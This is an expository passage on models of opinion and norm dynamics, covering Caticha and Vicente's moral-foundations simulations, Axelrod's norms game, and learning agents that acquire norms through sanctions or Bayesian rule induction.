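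Bounded confidence can also have different limits for higher and lower opinions, as in the University of Frankfurt's interactive demonstration, *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence*. Suppose owners listen to cut-offs up to 30 points lower than their own, but only to those less than 10 points higher. When owners at 40 and 60 meet, the higher one moves halfway, to 50, and the lower one doesn't move. At their next meeting, the higher one moves to 45. They are then close enough to listen to each other, and they settle on 42.5 instead of the original midpoint, 50. A low cut-off makes a car choose the wall more often, so this asymmetry would favour pedestrians.

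### Published simulations of car settings

Researchers have proposed giving owners an "ethical knob" instead of a choice between two settings. Sell (2023), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a version with three positions. The altruist position puts other people's lives first, the egoist puts the occupants first, and the impartial treats everyone equally. Sell argues against letting owners choose and cites computer simulations in support of a mandatory utilitarian setting. With a mandatory setting, peer influence could change owners' opinions of the law but not how their cars behave.

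In another simulation, the car learns the knob's position. The simulation starts with a population of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A *genetic algorithm* improves the population by repeatedly keeping the best performers and making modified copies of them. The networks learn from collisions, and the goal is a compromise between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values.

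The simulation doesn't model peer influence, although successful members of the population get copied and society's values affect the result. A network that descends from a successful one has not changed its choice in response to a neighbour's. The trade-off with social values is part of the goal that the designers set. To model peer influence, they would have to let the passengers' own preferences change when they learn how other people set their knobs.

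The type of control could affect how influence spreads. An owner whose neighbours influence her slightly can only keep her setting or reverse it if she has a switch, which makes thresholds and tipping plausible. A finely graded knob lets her move a little, as she does under the averaging rules. A town might therefore be more likely to reach a compromise if manufacturers install knobs instead of switches, though nobody seems to have tested this on real owners.

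### What one experiment cannot settle

The fitted town's two parameters come from two percentages, and sampling error alone makes them quite uncertain. If the 20-point gap between the groups is the average over all three scenarios, the test statistic that de Melo and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 31 points. Across that range, *b* goes from about 0.75 to 2.7, and the social multiplier from about 1.2 to 2.3. All these values of *b* are below 4, so the town wouldn't tip, but this conclusion depends on the logistic curve being right.

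The resting share of 36% is also uncertain, because it depends on which scenario Blumenthal's percentages describe. If they come from the scenario with the lowest risk to pedestrians, participants had read figures of 5% and 55%, and the town settles near 46%. If they come from the scenario with the highest risk, the figures were 35% and 85%, and it settles near 27%. The value of *b* stays the same because the two figures are always 50 points apart. The published data could show which scenario the percentages describe.

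Other problems require new experiments. A curve with two adjustable numbers can usually pass through two points, so we can't tell from the data whether people respond smoothly to the share or suddenly when it passes some level. The thresholds example showed that this difference can decide whether the town tips. Participants also answered within one session, while the simulated owners respond to the latest share every month for years. Real owners might get used to their neighbours' choices, or commit to a setting and stop looking. This experiment also kept the driver's risk at 90%. Participants in the earlier experiments chose the wall more often when that risk was lower, so *a* would probably be higher at lower risks, and *b* might change too.

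The experiment provides no data for calibrating the averaging and bounded confidence rules. It recorded choices between two settings, but calibrating those rules requires measuring how far people's opinions move and whom they ignore. Researchers could measure both with the slider version of the task by asking participants for a cut-off, showing them another person's, and asking again.

A better experiment for the first two rules would tell different groups that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of owners had chosen the wall, and tell another group nothing. A steep rise in wall choices between two neighbouring figures would be evidence of thresholds. If participants then saw their own group's real choices over many rounds, the researchers could check whether groups with different starting shares converge, as the fitted town predicts. They would need many groups, because members of a group influence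 one another and each group therefore provides only one observation of where a town ends up. The shortage of good estimates isn't limited to moral choices. Blume, Brock and colleagues reviewed attempts to measure social interactions across economics and concluded that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

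## Simulated citizens whose moral opinions adapt to their neighbours

Caticha and Vicente give each simulated person five numbers, rather than the single setting or opinion that each owner in the simulated town could revise. The numbers describe what she cares about when she judges right and wrong, and they change in response to her neighbours' judgements. Caticha and Vicente compare these simulated people with 14,250 Americans who answered a questionnaire about morality, and conclude that liberals and conservatives end up with different values partly because conservatives rely more on people who agree with them.

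### Five moral foundations

The five numbers come from *moral foundations theory*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. On this theory, people judge mostly by intuition, and their intuitions fall into a few groups, or foundations. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) summarises them as follows:

- care, which is about protecting the vulnerable
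- fairness, which sustains cooperation
- loyalty, which binds groups together
- authority, which orders hierarchies
- purity, which rejects what seems degrading

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six questions on each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to a moral judgement. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the examples "whether or not someone suffered emotionally", which measures care, and "whether or not someone conformed to the traditions of society", which measures authority. In the other half, respondents rate how far they agree with a moral statement. Their score on each foundation is an average between 0 and 5.

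American liberals tend to value care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives value all five more equally. Psychologists call care and fairness the *individualizing* foundations and the other three the *binding* ones.

### How one judgement changes another

In the model, a simulated person's moral weights form a list of five numbers, or vector, called **J**. An issue is another vector, **x**, which describes how it bears on each foundation. Both vectors have length 1, meaning that their squared numbers add up to 1, so that nobody counts as more moral than anyone else. Her judgement is

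*h* = **J** · **x**,

which is a weighted sum, like the utilities in the Moral Machine models. A positive *h* is approval, a negative *h* is disapproval, and the size shows how strongly she feels.

Suppose Greta's weights on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity are (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0). An employee has publicly accused her boss of mistreating a colleague. The accusation serves care and fairness but goes against loyalty and authority, so we can write it as (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0). Greta's judgement is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.6, so she approves fairly strongly.

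When Greta hears a neighbour's judgement, her new weights are

**J** + ε × *F* × **x**, rescaled to length 1.

Here ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The push, *F*, equals the neighbour's judgement if the two disagree. If they agree, it equals the neighbour's judgement multiplied by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that represents Greta's learning style. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, two different neighbours would have these effects:

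| Neighbour's judgement | Push | Greta's new weights | Her new judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (agrees) | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.09, 0.09, 0 | 0.61 |
| −0.8 (disagrees) | −0.8 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.15, 0.15, 0 | 0.54 |

(On this issue, judgements as strong as 0.8 or −0.8 require a negative weight on some foundation, which the model allows.)

Agreement always strengthens Greta's opinion, even when the neighbour feels less strongly than she does. A neighbour at 0.3 would raise her judgement by about 0.004, whereas under the averaging rule he would lower it. The model also differs from bounded confidence, in which people ignore distant opinions, because its citizens learn most from neighbours who take the opposite side.

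Caticha and Vicente call people with δ = 0 novelty seekers, because they learn only from disagreement. People with δ = 1 learn as much from agreement as from disagreement. Everyone responds fully to disagreement, so people with a higher δ are open to more influence overall.

### From one conversation to a society

Caticha and Vicente average all the issues under discussion into a single vector, **Z**, which they call the *Zeitgeist*, so the simulated people don't debate issues one at a time. Each person's opinion is **J** · **Z**, where **J** is the vector of her weights. It is 1 if **J** matches **Z** exactly and 0 if the two are orthogonal.

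They also express the learning rule as a *psychological cost*. For two neighbours with opinions *h*₁ and *h*₂, the cost is

- −*h*₁*h*₂ if they disagree, which is a positive number
- −δ*h*₁*h*₂ if they agree, which is negative and therefore a benefit.

With δ = 0.2, opinions of 0.6 and −0.8 cost 0.48, while opinions of 0.6 and 0.8 bring a benefit of 0.096. Following the learning rule amounts to taking a small step that lowers this cost. The *social cost* is the sum over all pairs of neighbours. (The caption to the paper's graph of the cost drops the minus sign for agreement, but the equation in the text is right.)

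The simulation then adds noise. At each step, the program picks a person and proposes a random change to her weights. She accepts it if it lowers the social cost. If it raises the social cost by an amount *C*, she accepts it with probability e^(−α*C*), where α is *peer pressure*. Strong peer pressure is the same thing as low noise in this model. If a change adds 0.1 to the social cost, she accepts it 82% of the time when α is 2, but only 45% of the time when α is 8.

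Each society has 400 members in a *scale-free* network, where most people have few contacts and a few have very many. The program builds the network by adding people one at a time, and newcomers are more likely to link to those who already have many contacts. As a result, people with twice as many contacts are about an eighth as common. Caticha and Vicente acknowledge that real social networks cluster differently. A square grid gave broadly similar results, though the scale-free network matched the questionnaires better.

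Everyone in a simulated society has the same learning style, δ. This assumption rests on repeats of the Sherif and Asch experiments in which people conformed much less to members of another group. Caticha and Vicente take this to the extreme by letting only people with the same learning style influence one another. But those experiments grouped people by membership rather than by how they learn. The assumption also prevents simulated liberals and conservatives from interacting. A later paper, *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society* (Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues, 2013), reports that societies with mixed learning styles behaved similarly, but gives no figures.

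### Comparing the simulation with the questionnaires

The 14,250 respondents rated their politics from very liberal to very conservative, and nearly three quarters were at least slightly liberal. Caticha and Vicente rescaled each person's five scores to a vector of length 1. No questionnaire measures the Zeitgeist, so they used the average weights of the conservative and very conservative respondents in its place. They calculated each person's *overlap* with it, **J** · **Z**.

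They interpret the overlap as a measure of how many foundations a person relies on. If all five have equal weight in the Zeitgeist, someone who weights *k* of them equally and ignores the rest has an overlap of √(*k*/5), which is 0.63 for two foundations and 1 for all five.

| Self-described politics | Respondents | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 2,919 | 0.825 | 0.084 |
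| Liberal | 5,604 | 0.877 | 0.069 |
| Slightly liberal | 2,009 | 0.907 | 0.063 |
| Moderate | 1,448 | 0.932 | 0.056 |
| Slightly conservative | 879 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| Conservative | 1,087 | 0.979 | 0.026 |
| Very conservative | 300 | 0.976 | 0.040 |

By that formula, the very liberal average corresponds to about 3.4 foundations and the conservative average to about 4.8.

In the simulation, the overlap depends on δ and peer pressure. When both are low, noise wins, people's weights point in all directions and the average overlap is zero. When either rises far enough, the society crosses a boundary and its members begin to share a direction. Physicists call this kind of change a *phase transition*. The boundary lies roughly where α equals a constant divided by δ, so a society with half the δ needs twice the peer pressure to develop any common view. (The social cost stays the same if everybody's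 opinion changes sign, so a society could equally well unite against the Zeitgeist. The simulations avoid this by starting with everyone aligned with it.)

Caticha and Vicente match a simulated society to a political group by fixing α and finding the δ that gives the society the same average overlap as the group. At every α they tried between 6 and 12, conservatives had a higher δ than liberals. Both groups are on the ordered side of the boundary, but liberals are closer to it. The model predicts that opinions vary less in a society with a higher δ, and the standard deviations in the table mostly fall from liberals to conservatives.

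### Does the match show a difference in learning?

Matching the averages is no test of the model, since each group has its own adjustable δ. Vicente and colleagues set a harder test by fitting the whole distribution of overlaps in six groups, with one δ for each group and a shared value for total peer pressure. They also derived an approximate formula for how common each opinion *h* should be:

P(*h*) is proportional to (1 − *h*²) × e^(*ch*), where *c* = δ × *k* × α × *m*.

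Here *k* is the number of neighbours and *m* is the average opinion.

The formula undermines the conclusion about learning styles, because δ appears only in a product with peer pressure and the number of neighbours. A society with δ = 0.2 and α = 8 has the same distribution as one with δ = 0.4 and α = 4. Conservatives might therefore learn the same way liberals do, but feel more peer pressure or have more like-minded contacts. With this formula, Vicente and colleagues needed higher total peer pressure to reproduce the more conservative groups.

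This happens because almost everyone in the fitted societies is on the same side of the Zeitgeist. With hardly any disagreement, δ just scales the pressure to conform. The survey data also contain no disagreement in the model's sense, because questionnaire scores can't be negative and so no respondent can have a negative overlap.

A test on a real network supports the same conclusion. Vicente and colleagues replaced the artificial network, which averaged 22 contacts per person, with Princeton University's Facebook network of 6,596 people, who averaged about 89. They lowered the pressure per contact from 8 to 1.98 to keep the total the same, refitted δ, and got similar distributions. They find it remarkable that questionnaires can reveal something about a society's network. But if only total pressure matters, researchers can't tell from the answers whether people have many weak contacts or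 a few strong ones.

The formula also describes people who never meet and whose weights are scattered at random around a common direction (a von Mises–Fisher distribution), with *c* measuring how tightly they cluster. Schools or churches could produce such a pattern by teaching everyone the same values with varying success. As with the Moral Machine's country data, similar opinions don't show that people influenced one another.

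The formula also gets the amount of variation wrong. If we choose *c* to match each group's average overlap, the predicted standard deviation is 0.123 for the very liberal and 0.015 for conservatives, compared with 0.084 and 0.026 in the survey. The direction is right, but a narrowing is hardly surprising when a measure can't exceed 1 and the averages approach that limit. (The formula treats everyone as having the same number of contacts, so the full simulation's distributions differ somewhat.)

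A more serious problem is that the average member of every ordered society in the model points in the direction of the Zeitgeist, and liberals have lower overlaps only because they are more scattered around it. According to moral foundations theory, however, liberals systematically favour care and fairness. Someone who gave each binding foundation about a quarter of the weight she gave care or fairness would have an overlap of 0.825, the average for the very liberal group. A group of such people could agree perfectly and still look disordered, because the researchers measured them against the conservative average.

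Anyone could check this by calculating each group's average weights from the data Vicente and colleagues published. The model couldn't explain such a shift, because it treats the five foundations as interchangeable and doesn't predict which ones liberals would value less. Caticha and Vicente acknowledge this and leave the differences between foundations to evolutionary explanations.

The speed of change is a better test. Vicente and colleagues let a society settle, turned the Zeitgeist by 108 degrees, and measured how long the distribution of opinions took to settle again. Societies with the δ of liberal and very liberal respondents, roughly 0.20 to 0.35, settled fastest. Conservative societies took longer, as did those close to the boundary with disorder. The researchers hadn't chosen δ to produce this result, and they say the opposite result would have contradicted their interpretation.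 New issues can also put neighbours on opposite sides, and then δ and peer pressure have different effects. However, the only human evidence they offer for the prediction is the common belief that liberals adapt faster. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same respondents through a real change in public debate.

### Later versions of the model

In the first two papers, δ is an assumption. In *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015) try to explain where learning styles come from. Each simulated person first goes through a formative phase, in which she hears a random number of opinions and learns from them nearly optimally. At first, agreement and disagreement affect her equally, because she has no firm expectations and so nothing surprises her. With experience, she learns more from disagreement and less from agreement. Her style then stops changing,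 and she joins a society of 400 people with the same style.

Societies whose members had heard few opinions when young resembled conservatives, and those whose members had heard many resembled liberals. Caticha and colleagues connect this with a study in which people who had more friends in adolescence were more likely to be liberal as adults. The study found this relationship only in people with two copies of a particular gene variant, and the model does not include genes.

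They also found that raising peer pressure makes a liberal society look more conservative. They compare this to reports that Americans became more conservative after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they cite another study in which people became more conservative under threat without any social interaction, so peer pressure may not be the cause.

This version uses a different learning rule, and its simulated people learn only whether a neighbour is for or against something. It still matches the same kind of questionnaire data, so we can't determine from the data which rule people follow.

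*Homo Entropicus, the emotional agent and societies of Neural Networks* (Alves and Caticha, 2021) drops the separation between camps. Each simulated person tracks how much she distrusts each of the others. When she disagrees with someone she trusts or agrees with someone she distrusts, she is surprised and revises either her opinion or her trust, whichever she is less sure of. If she distrusts someone enough, she learns the opposite of what he says.

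They compared this model with votes by panels of three judges in the US Courts of Appeals. Like the real judges, the simulated ones voted partly according to their own party and partly according to who else was on the panel. The simulated judges reproduced the data only if they trusted colleagues from the other party and were confident in that trust. Simulated judges who followed only their politics, or only the law, didn't fit the data. When larger simulated societies polarised, people divided over the issues before they came to distrust each other if there were many issues, but the distrust came first if there were few.

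Other researchers have replaced equations with language models. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) told language models to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and compared their questionnaire answers with human data. Each simulated person answers separately, so the results can't show how moral opinions spread.

### The evidence behind δ and the foundations

The questionnaires can't separate δ from peer pressure, so the case for δ depends on other evidence. Caticha and Vicente rely mainly on a brain experiment from 2007, in which 43 people had to press a button when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. Pressing by mistake produced a stronger electrical response in participants who called themselves liberal (*r* = 0.59). Caticha and Vicente take this as a sign that liberals are more at ease with new information, but the experiment didn't test how people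 learn moral values from neighbours. The values of δ were also fitted to the questionnaires, without measuring how the respondents learn.

The finding itself is also in doubt. Kremláček, Musil and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 Czech students in *Neural Correlates of Liberalism and Conservatism in a Post-communist Country* (2019) and found no significant relationship (ρ = −0.11, *p* = 0.297). By their calculation, they had a 99.9% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5 and a 71% chance if it were half that size. "Liberal" may mean something different in the Czech Republic, so they also scored the students' views on issues such as gay marriage and gun ownership, but found no relationship with those scores either.

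The reviews disagree about what counts as a replication. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that the finding was replicated and extended, because the brain response was related to egalitarian and traditional attitudes. In *Error- and inhibitory-related brain activity associated with political ideology*, Marzuki, Gloy and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 34 Canadian undergraduates by the same team, in which the original one-question political scale was not significantly related to the brain response. They concluded that no direct replication had succeeded, and planned one with 320 participants in eight laboratories.

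Moral foundations theory has held up better, and researchers still use its questionnaire widely, but its five foundations are not independent. In data from 1,282 Norwegians described in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between these two groups of foundations were only 0.08 to 0.37. Two numbers might therefore capture much of what the model represents with five.

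The model's predictions depend on the number of dimensions. The factor (1 − *h*²) in the formula applies only to five dimensions. With two, it becomes 1/√(1 − *h*²), which puts many more people close to a perfect overlap. Vicente and colleagues mention a sixth foundation, liberty, which researchers added to describe libertarians. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) already uses a revised questionnaire from 2023. Researchers would need to check the model's match with the data again for each change.

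### From grading statements to choosing between options

Caticha and Vicente model how people grade a statement, not how they choose in a dilemma, partly to stay out of the debate between deontology and consequentialism. One of their simulated people could disapprove both of a car hitting the wall and of it hitting the pedestrians, and the model wouldn't predict which she would choose.

A natural extension would give each option its own vector and make the choice depend on the difference between the two judgements:

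P(wall) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(**J** · **x**(wall) − **J** · **x**(pedestrians)))),

where *s* determines how reliably she chooses the option she judges better. This is the kind of model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine, except that neighbours could now change a person's weights.

The vectors would have to change too. Because every issue's vector has length 1, injuring one person and injuring five in the same way give the same vector, so the model can't represent the number of victims. It also can't represent the owner's own safety, which isn't a moral foundation but clearly affected choices in the tunnel. The simulated people would have to learn from particular dilemmas instead of an average Zeitgeist, usually by seeing what a neighbour chose but not how strongly she felt. The rule in the 2015 paper, where people see only whether a neighbour is for or against something, would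 be a good starting point.

An experiment could also measure δ directly. Researchers would estimate participants' moral weights from their judgements of a series of dilemmas, randomly show each participant a person who agreed with them, one who disagreed equally strongly, or nobody, and then estimate the weights again. If agreement changed participants' weights a fifth as much as disagreement did, their δ would be 0.2. The researchers could then check whether δ was really higher among conservatives.

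## How norms spread through punishment, imitation and learning

Caticha and Vicente's simulated people influence one another only by voicing opinions. Real people can also punish those who break their norms. A *sanction* is a reward or penalty that one agent gives another for following or breaking a norm. Imposing a penalty usually takes effort or loses the punisher some goodwill, so a simulation of norms has to explain why agents do it.

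### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this question in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) with a simulation called the norms game. In each round, each of 20 simulated people gets one chance to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Before deciding, the player learns the chance that each of the others will see her, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1 every time. Anyone who sees her cheat can punish her, which takes 9 points from her and 2 from the punisher.

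Two traits determine what a person does. She cheats if her *boldness* is higher than the chance that any given person will see her. Her *vengefulness* is the probability that she punishes a cheater she has seen. Both traits range from 0 to 1 in steps of a seventh, and everyone starts with random values.

After each generation of four rounds, the program compares scores. People at least one standard deviation above the average get two copies in the next generation, people at least one standard deviation below it get none, and the rest get one. A few random mutations keep the population varied. The copying can represent imitation as well as reproduction, since people may drop a strategy that is doing badly and take up one that is doing well. Reading it as imitation requires the strong assumption that people can tell how vengeful a successful neighbour is.

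If each of the 19 others has a one-half chance of seeing an agent cheat, and the average vengefulness is *V*, the cheater should expect 19 × 0.5 × *V* punishments of 9 points each, or a loss of 85.5*V*. Cheating gains her 3 points, so she comes out ahead on average only if *V* is below 3 / 85.5, or about 3.5%. If witnesses punish one cheat in 25, she should expect to lose more than she gains.

The exact threshold depends on how success is measured. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and pointed out that copying depends on relative scores. Cheating also takes a point from everyone else, and each of them loses an average of *V* points by punishing the cheater. Relative to them, the cheater gains 4 + *V* points and loses 85.5*V*, so she comes out ahead as long as *V* is below about 4.7%.

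### Why punishment dies out

The norm against cheating can erode despite the low threshold, because punishers lose points while any deterrent effect protects lenient people equally. Suppose five of the others cheat every round, and a witness has an even chance of seeing each of them. Over four rounds, she will score 20 points lower on average if she always punishes than if she never does. The program therefore tends to copy lenient people, and once vengefulness has fallen far enough, it starts to copy bold ones.

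Punishing can occasionally be a winning strategy because it can hurt a rival more than the punisher. Galan and Izquierdo imagine a population in which nobody punishes and only two people cheat, both of them every time. Each cheater makes 2 points per round, after losing one point to the other's cheating. If one starts punishing the other, her own score falls to 1 on average, but her rival's falls to −2.5, so she has the highest score in the population. With many cheaters to punish, she loses more points and this advantage disappears.

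Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm should usually collapse, with boldness very high and vengefulness very low. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and confirmed his conclusion. Their mathematical version of the game has only one stable state, in which everybody always cheats and nobody punishes.

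### Punishing people who don't punish

Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing anyone who lets a cheater go. When a witness does nothing, each of the 18 people other than her and the cheater has the same chance of noticing as they had of noticing the original cheating. Anyone who notices can take 9 points from her, losing 2 points themselves. Each person is as vengeful towards lenient witnesses as towards cheaters.

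If that chance is one half, a witness who does nothing should expect to lose 18 × 0.5 × *V* × 9 = 81*V* points. She would lose only 2 points by punishing the cheater, so she is better off punishing once *V* is above about 2.5%.

Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations. The norm survived in all of them, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times. The norm almost always survived the first 100 generations in their runs too, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued towards a million. The initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other.

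The norm fails because widespread vengefulness removes the incentive to punish. When people are very vengeful, the only cheats worth trying are those that hardly anyone will see. If each person has a 0.5% chance of seeing, a witness who does nothing should expect to lose only 18 × 0.005 × 9 = 0.81 points, even if everyone is fully vengeful. Punishing the cheat would lose the witness 2 points, so it is better to look away. Often nobody cheats at all, so vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score and can drift downwards by chance. If it is low when a bold person next appears, she gets away with cheating and the program copies her.

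Surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from cheating from 3 points to 10. In a fully vengeful population, cheating improves a person's relative score if the chance that each of the others sees her is below (gain + 1) / 169. This threshold is 2.4% for a gain of 3 and 6.5% for a gain of 10. With the larger gain, people also cheat when they are more likely to be seen, so lenient witnesses are punished for their leniency more often and vengefulness stays high.

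Other changes to the model made the norm collapse. In Axelrod's version, a person can gain at most 3 points per round by cheating, but can lose up to 171 for cheating and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the penalty for lenient witnesses and the points lost by those who impose it, and the norm quickly collapsed. They consider these smaller values more realistic, since people complain about a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom about the colleagues who didn't complain. They also tried three other ways of favouring successful strategies, all as reasonable as Axelrod's, and got substantially different results. When the program repeatedly picked two people at random and copied the one with the higher score, the norm almost always collapsed.

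The importance of the collapse after a million generations depends on how much time a generation represents. If it is a month, like the steps in the simulated town of car owners, Axelrod's 100 generations cover about eight years and a million cover 83,000, which is longer than any real town stays the same. Galan and Izquierdo reply that a generation has no defined length in the model, so nobody can tell which part of a run to compare with a real society. Their result with smaller penalties is more damaging because the norm fails early.

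The model may also underestimate how willing people are to punish. Its simulated people punish cheaters only because they fear being punished themselves, whereas research that Galan and Izquierdo cite suggests that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers. Someone whose satisfaction outweighs the 2 points lost by punishing doesn't need a metanorm. To find out whether real punishment declines over time, researchers would have to measure what people lose and gain by punishing, instead of choosing payoffs for a game.

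### Conventions that need no punishment

Some norms survive without enforcement because breaking them brings no benefit. In *Emergence of Norms through Social Learning* (2007), Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau studied agents that repeatedly play a simple game with changing partners. Each agent learns from its own payoffs, and the population can settle on a convention without anyone announcing it.

For example, when two cars meet on a narrow road, each driver scores 1 point if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and loses 1 point otherwise. If a share *p* of drivers keep right, keeping right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average and keeping left earns 1 − 2*p*. When 55% keep right, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, so a driver will need many encounters to notice the difference. When 80% keep right, they are 0.6 and −0.6. The majority therefore grows slowly at first and then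 faster, and which side it favours depends on chance.

Unlike the owners in the simulated town, who heard the overall share every month, these drivers never learn it. Their partners' behaviour affects them only through their own successes and near misses.

This kind of learning can explain why everyone drives on the right, but it can't by itself explain a norm that requires sacrifice. It wouldn't sustain the wall setting in the four-owner points game, for example, where protecting yourself always earns more points.

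### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn both what to punish and what to avoid. Each agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The agents represent machines that must operate alongside each other but have different goals, such as self-driving cars from rival companies. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, also see the model as a possible tool for studying human norms.

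In one of their two games, 16 agents pick red, green and blue berries. A colour ripens faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can usually recognise a freeloader.

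Agents can zap one another. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for a while. Every agent receives a public record of each opportunity to zap, which includes what the agent with that opportunity saw and whether it zapped, with not zapping counted as approval.

Each agent uses this record to train its own *classifier*, a network that predicts from a scene whether the group would disapprove. Training gives zaps and missed opportunities equal total weight, although missed opportunities are far more common. An invented record of 1,000 opportunities shows why this matters:

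| Colour of the other agent | Opportunities | Zaps | Share of all zaps | Share of all missed opportunities | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 500 | 40 | 80% | 48% | 0.62 |
| Blue | 500 | 10 | 20% | 52% | 0.28 |

An ideal classifier outputs the share of zaps divided by the sum of the two shares. Grey agents are zapped only 8% of the time, but the output for them is above 0.5, which counts as disapproval.

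An agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. In this example, agents would zap grey targets more often and blue ones less, so the next record would show a clearer pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Agents receive no bonus for planting the right colour themselves, and learn to do so only because being zapped lowers their reward.

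Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more reward overall. They didn't zap any less in the berry game than groups without it, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps. In the other game, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the benefit was smaller if agents trained their classifiers only on the sanctions they saw themselves.

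Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a colour ripens in proportion to its share of the field, an all-blue field produces three times as many berries as an even mixture, so even this norm is better than having none. But an all-red field would produce just as many berries, give half the agents double the reward and leave the other half no worse off. A group that started by punishing the wrong colours had no way to discover this together.

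### Why a pointless rule can help

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier partway through each run because the group's reward otherwise rose early on and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once the agents stop freeloading, the record no longer contains examples of freeloading being punished, and the classifier can no longer recognise it. Axelrod's metanorm had a similar weakness, since vengefulness drifted when there was nobody to punish.

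A rule that agents break often could therefore be useful even if it has no other purpose. Some of the same researchers tested a related idea in a simulation where agents forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so agents have trouble learning which berry made them ill. When the poisonous berry is taboo, other agents punish any agent that eats it, and this immediate penalty makes it easier to learn to avoid the berry.

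In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, and the group's overall returns rose further. They explain that arbitrary rules can teach agents how to enforce and comply with norms in general, which helps them enforce the rules that matter. For example, if agents break the pointless rule three times for every time they break the useful one, an agent learning to punish gets four times as much practice as it would from the useful rule alone.

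According to Vinitsky and colleagues, the classifier in this simulation was made by hand. The agents didn't invent these taboos, so the result concerns how agents learn to enforce a given rule, not where rules come from. It also depends on the agents starting with no idea how to punish. Practice at punishing would presumably be less useful to adults who already know how, and they would still have to give up a perfectly good berry.

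### Inferring rules from behaviour

Agents can also learn a norm without punishment. If people keep walking past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a newcomer can guess there is a rule against taking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that make such guesses. Each agent considers 68 possible rules about apples, territory, a river that needs cleaning and payment for the cleaners. It assumes that everyone else may be following the same rules while pursuing their own interests.

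The agent revises its belief in each rule separately with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if the rule exists) / P(behaviour if it doesn't).

Suppose a newcomer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that taking apples from someone else's land is forbidden. The odds are then 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Suppose a hungry agent would leave the apples alone 90% of the time if the rule existed and 30% of the time if it didn't. Each hungry agent the newcomer sees leaving them alone multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

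| What the newcomer has seen | Odds | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.053 | 5% |
| One agent leaves the apples | 0.16 | 14% |
| Two | 0.47 | 32% |
| Three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Four | 4.3 | 81% |
| Five | 12.8 | 93% |
| Six | 38.4 | 97% |
| Then one agent takes an apple | 5.5 | 85% |

The last row uses the opposite probabilities, 10% if the rule exists and 70% if it doesn't, so a single violation divides the odds that the rule exists by seven. If the newcomer obeys a rule only when it is at least 95% confident that the rule exists, it starts obeying after the sixth observation and stops after the violation.

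In the actual model, these probabilities come from planning. The newcomer calculates each action's value to the other agent, with and without the rule, and assumes that more valuable actions are more likely. With two options, this gives the same logistic curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data. The 70% in the example means that taking the apple is worth 0.85 more than leaving it, and the 10% means that breaking the rule lowers the value of taking it by about 3.

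Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five rules. The learner picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions. It had trouble with a rule that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist. Its average confidence in the rule reached only 40%.

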